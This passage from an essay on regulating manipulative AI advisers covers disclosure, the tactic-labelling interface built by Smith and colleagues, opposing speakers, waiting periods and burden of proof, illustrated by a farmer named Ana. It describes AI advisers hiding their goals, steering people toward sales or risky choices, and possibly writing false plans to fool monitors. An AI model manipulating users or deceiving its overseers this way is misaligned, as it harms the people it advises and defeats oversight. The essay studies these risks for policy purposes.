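Disclosure may do less to weaken an honest campaign. Participants learned that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal, which is a good reason to distrust it, and an honest campaign would have no such orders to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of disclosing those orders from the effect of disclosing the aim. In the earlier experiment on conspiracy theories, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds had no clear effect, though that experiment could have missed a moderate one. To separate the two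 effects, researchers could repeat the British experiment with a chatbot that has no instruction to hide anything.

A company can also describe its aims falsely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. An auditor would have to compare what the company says about its adviser with the adviser's instructions, training and sources of income.

### Naming the tactics as they happen

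The interface that Smith and colleagues built goes further by showing people, during the conversation, which tactics an AI is using. Participants chose a topic they felt unsure about and exchanged at least seven messages with a harmful AI adviser, which might, for example, secretly steer them towards risky investments.

About half of them saw a notice after the adviser's third reply, warning that it might be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and opened an explanation. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

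Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the adviser's goal without the interface and 3.3 points with it. People who used the interface also trusted the adviser's intentions much less. Even so, 40% of their messages contained no resistance. When they resisted, they disputed the adviser's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives.

Before each reply, the adviser wrote down which tactic it planned to use, and the interface took its labels from that plan, so it did not have to detect manipulation itself. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately. An AI classifier's agreement with them was barely better than chance, so the team abandoned the attempt.

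The result therefore supports requiring influencers to reveal their plans more than it supports relying on outsiders to spot manipulation. The labels would be misleading or missing if an adviser wrote a false plan or manipulated people without planning to.

Every participant talked to a harmful adviser, so we don't know how much the interface would undermine trust in an honest one. A general warning that the chatbot might be manipulative could have caused much of the interface's effect. If so, the same warning might make people reject good advice from an honest adviser. Researchers could test this by adding the warning and some mistaken tags to an adviser set up to give good advice.

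### An opponent, a pause and a way back

The remaining rules give Ana a chance to hear other views, to think alone, or to change her mind after acting. They don't restrict what the adviser says.

A rule could require an opposing speaker, who would supply the evidence an influencer leaves out. Ana's neighbour did this when he mentioned the railway. In experiments with weaker judges, people became more accurate after hearing a debate but not after hearing a single consultant, which gives the idea some support. The opponent would have to be about as capable as the influencer. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each conversation had only one persuader, and the AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the elite debaters. If opposing effects offset each other point for point, a listener who heard both would still move 4.6 points towards the AI's side, whichever side was right.

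A second AI could be an equal opponent, but equal opposition is a drawback when one side has the better case. The lecturer on herbal remedies would have to share his lesson with a brilliant defender of the remedy, and some students might leave less well informed. Two AI systems from one developer could also share the same mistaken theory, so neither would correct the other.

A waiting period away from the influencer helps the outcome test, because Ana can reflect without the adviser responding to her doubts. But waiting doesn't separate manipulation from good argument, because persuasion weakens with time. In the study of expert debaters, the effects of the AI and the human persuaders had both mostly faded after five to ten months.

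Waiting a week or two would also remove only part of the effect. When Strandberg and colleagues planted political opinions in people, roughly half of the initial shift remained after a week. Beliefs built up over thirty evenings may last longer. During the wait, the buyer might withdraw the offer, and in other cases the person might urgently need treatment or money.

Keeping the change reversible limits the damage from any breach the tests miss. The European Commission also treats irreversible harm as more serious under the EU's ban. But a right to cancel only helps people who want to use it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people in which AI models steered shoppers towards sponsored products.

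After these experiments, the researchers told participants what the AI had been doing, and the share who kept their chosen book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Perhaps most liked the book, or thought it too trivial to return.

Ana may have the same difficulty, even though a farm is not trivial, if she still believes what the adviser told her. Reversibility also makes the other party wait, and a buyer who might have to return the land in six months will probably offer less for it. Some changes can't be reversed at all. Even if a contract lets Ana take back her share, she will still have spent a year not speaking to her brothers.

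### Who has to prove it?

Even with these rules, a judge will sometimes be unable to tell whether a breach occurred, in which case the side with the burden of proof loses.

How sure the judge should be depends on which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability of a breach given all the evidence, M the harm of missing a breach, and W the harm of wrongly finding one. Finding a breach does less expected harm than clearing the influencer if

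p > W / (W + M)

If missing a breach is as bad as wrongly finding one, the judge should find a breach when its probability, p, is above 50%. If missing a breach is three times as bad as wrongly finding one, the threshold falls to 25%. If wrongly finding a breach is nine times as bad as missing one, the threshold rises to 90%.

One reason to presume a breach is that the company has most of the evidence. It knows how it trained the adviser and who pays for it, and it can run copies of the adviser on invented farms. Ana has only her memories and perhaps a transcript. If she has to prove her case, the company gains by keeping poor records and building an adviser nobody can understand. A presumption against the company would reverse that incentive. It would also protect people who don't complain because they don't know they were manipulated.

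One objection to presuming manipulation is that it is hard to prove that none took place. A teacher, a journalist or a friend could rarely do it, and a government could use the presumption to silence critics who had changed people's minds. The presumption would also treat Ana's belief as not her own until someone showed otherwise, which Quante's presumption of autonomy is meant to prevent. It might also fail against the most dangerous influencers, because an adviser far more intelligent than the court would be very good at producing evidence of its innocence. An honest but less capable adviser might be unable to prove its own.

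European law combines the two approaches. The European Commission wants a narrow reading of the ban, but doesn't require proof that harm has already occurred. It recommends more precaution where children and other vulnerable people may be at risk, and says that a system's opacity may affect whether authorities find a causal link. It leaves the burden of proof in compensation claims to other laws, such as those on defective products.

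A general presumption of breach seems too dangerous, because it would cover ordinary persuasion between people. It is easier to defend a presumption that applies only to commercial AI advisers that have broken a clear rule, for example by hiding a commission or deleting records. The company would then have to show that the violation made no difference. Teachers and journalists would be unaffected, and an honest company could avoid the presumption by following the rules.

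The standard of proof could also depend on the consequences of the finding. If the company was innocent, letting Ana cancel a sale does it limited harm, so a fairly low probability of breach could be enough. A fine of 7% of the company's turnover should require much stronger proof.

### Ana's month under the rules

In the suspicious version of the month, the adviser would have had to tell Ana on the first evening about the commission and its instructions to encourage a sale. Judging by the British experiment, this might have halved the adviser's influence or ended the conversations. The accuracy rule would have stopped the hints about her brothers unless the adviser had evidence for them. An opposing adviser, paid by someone with no interest in the sale, would probably have mentioned the railway station.

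Before signing, Ana would have had two weeks without the adviser. She would have had less reason to avoid her brothers, and might have spent a weekend with them. If she had still wanted to sell, she could have leased the land to the buyer for a year, with an option to complete the sale afterwards.

The adviser could still have mentioned her father's death, because the statement was true and short. It could also have waited until she was tired, unless its makers had to disclose that tactic or an interface labelled it. It might have guided her towards whichever of several accurate conclusions paid best if it could predict her well enough, although a flat fee would remove that motive.

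In the innocent version, the rules would have changed less, but they would have had drawbacks for Ana. The adviser would have taken longer to explain the accounts, and an opponent might have made a weak case for keeping the farm sound better than it was. The buyer might also have found another farm during the two-week waiting period, which would have hurt Ana if selling was the right decision.
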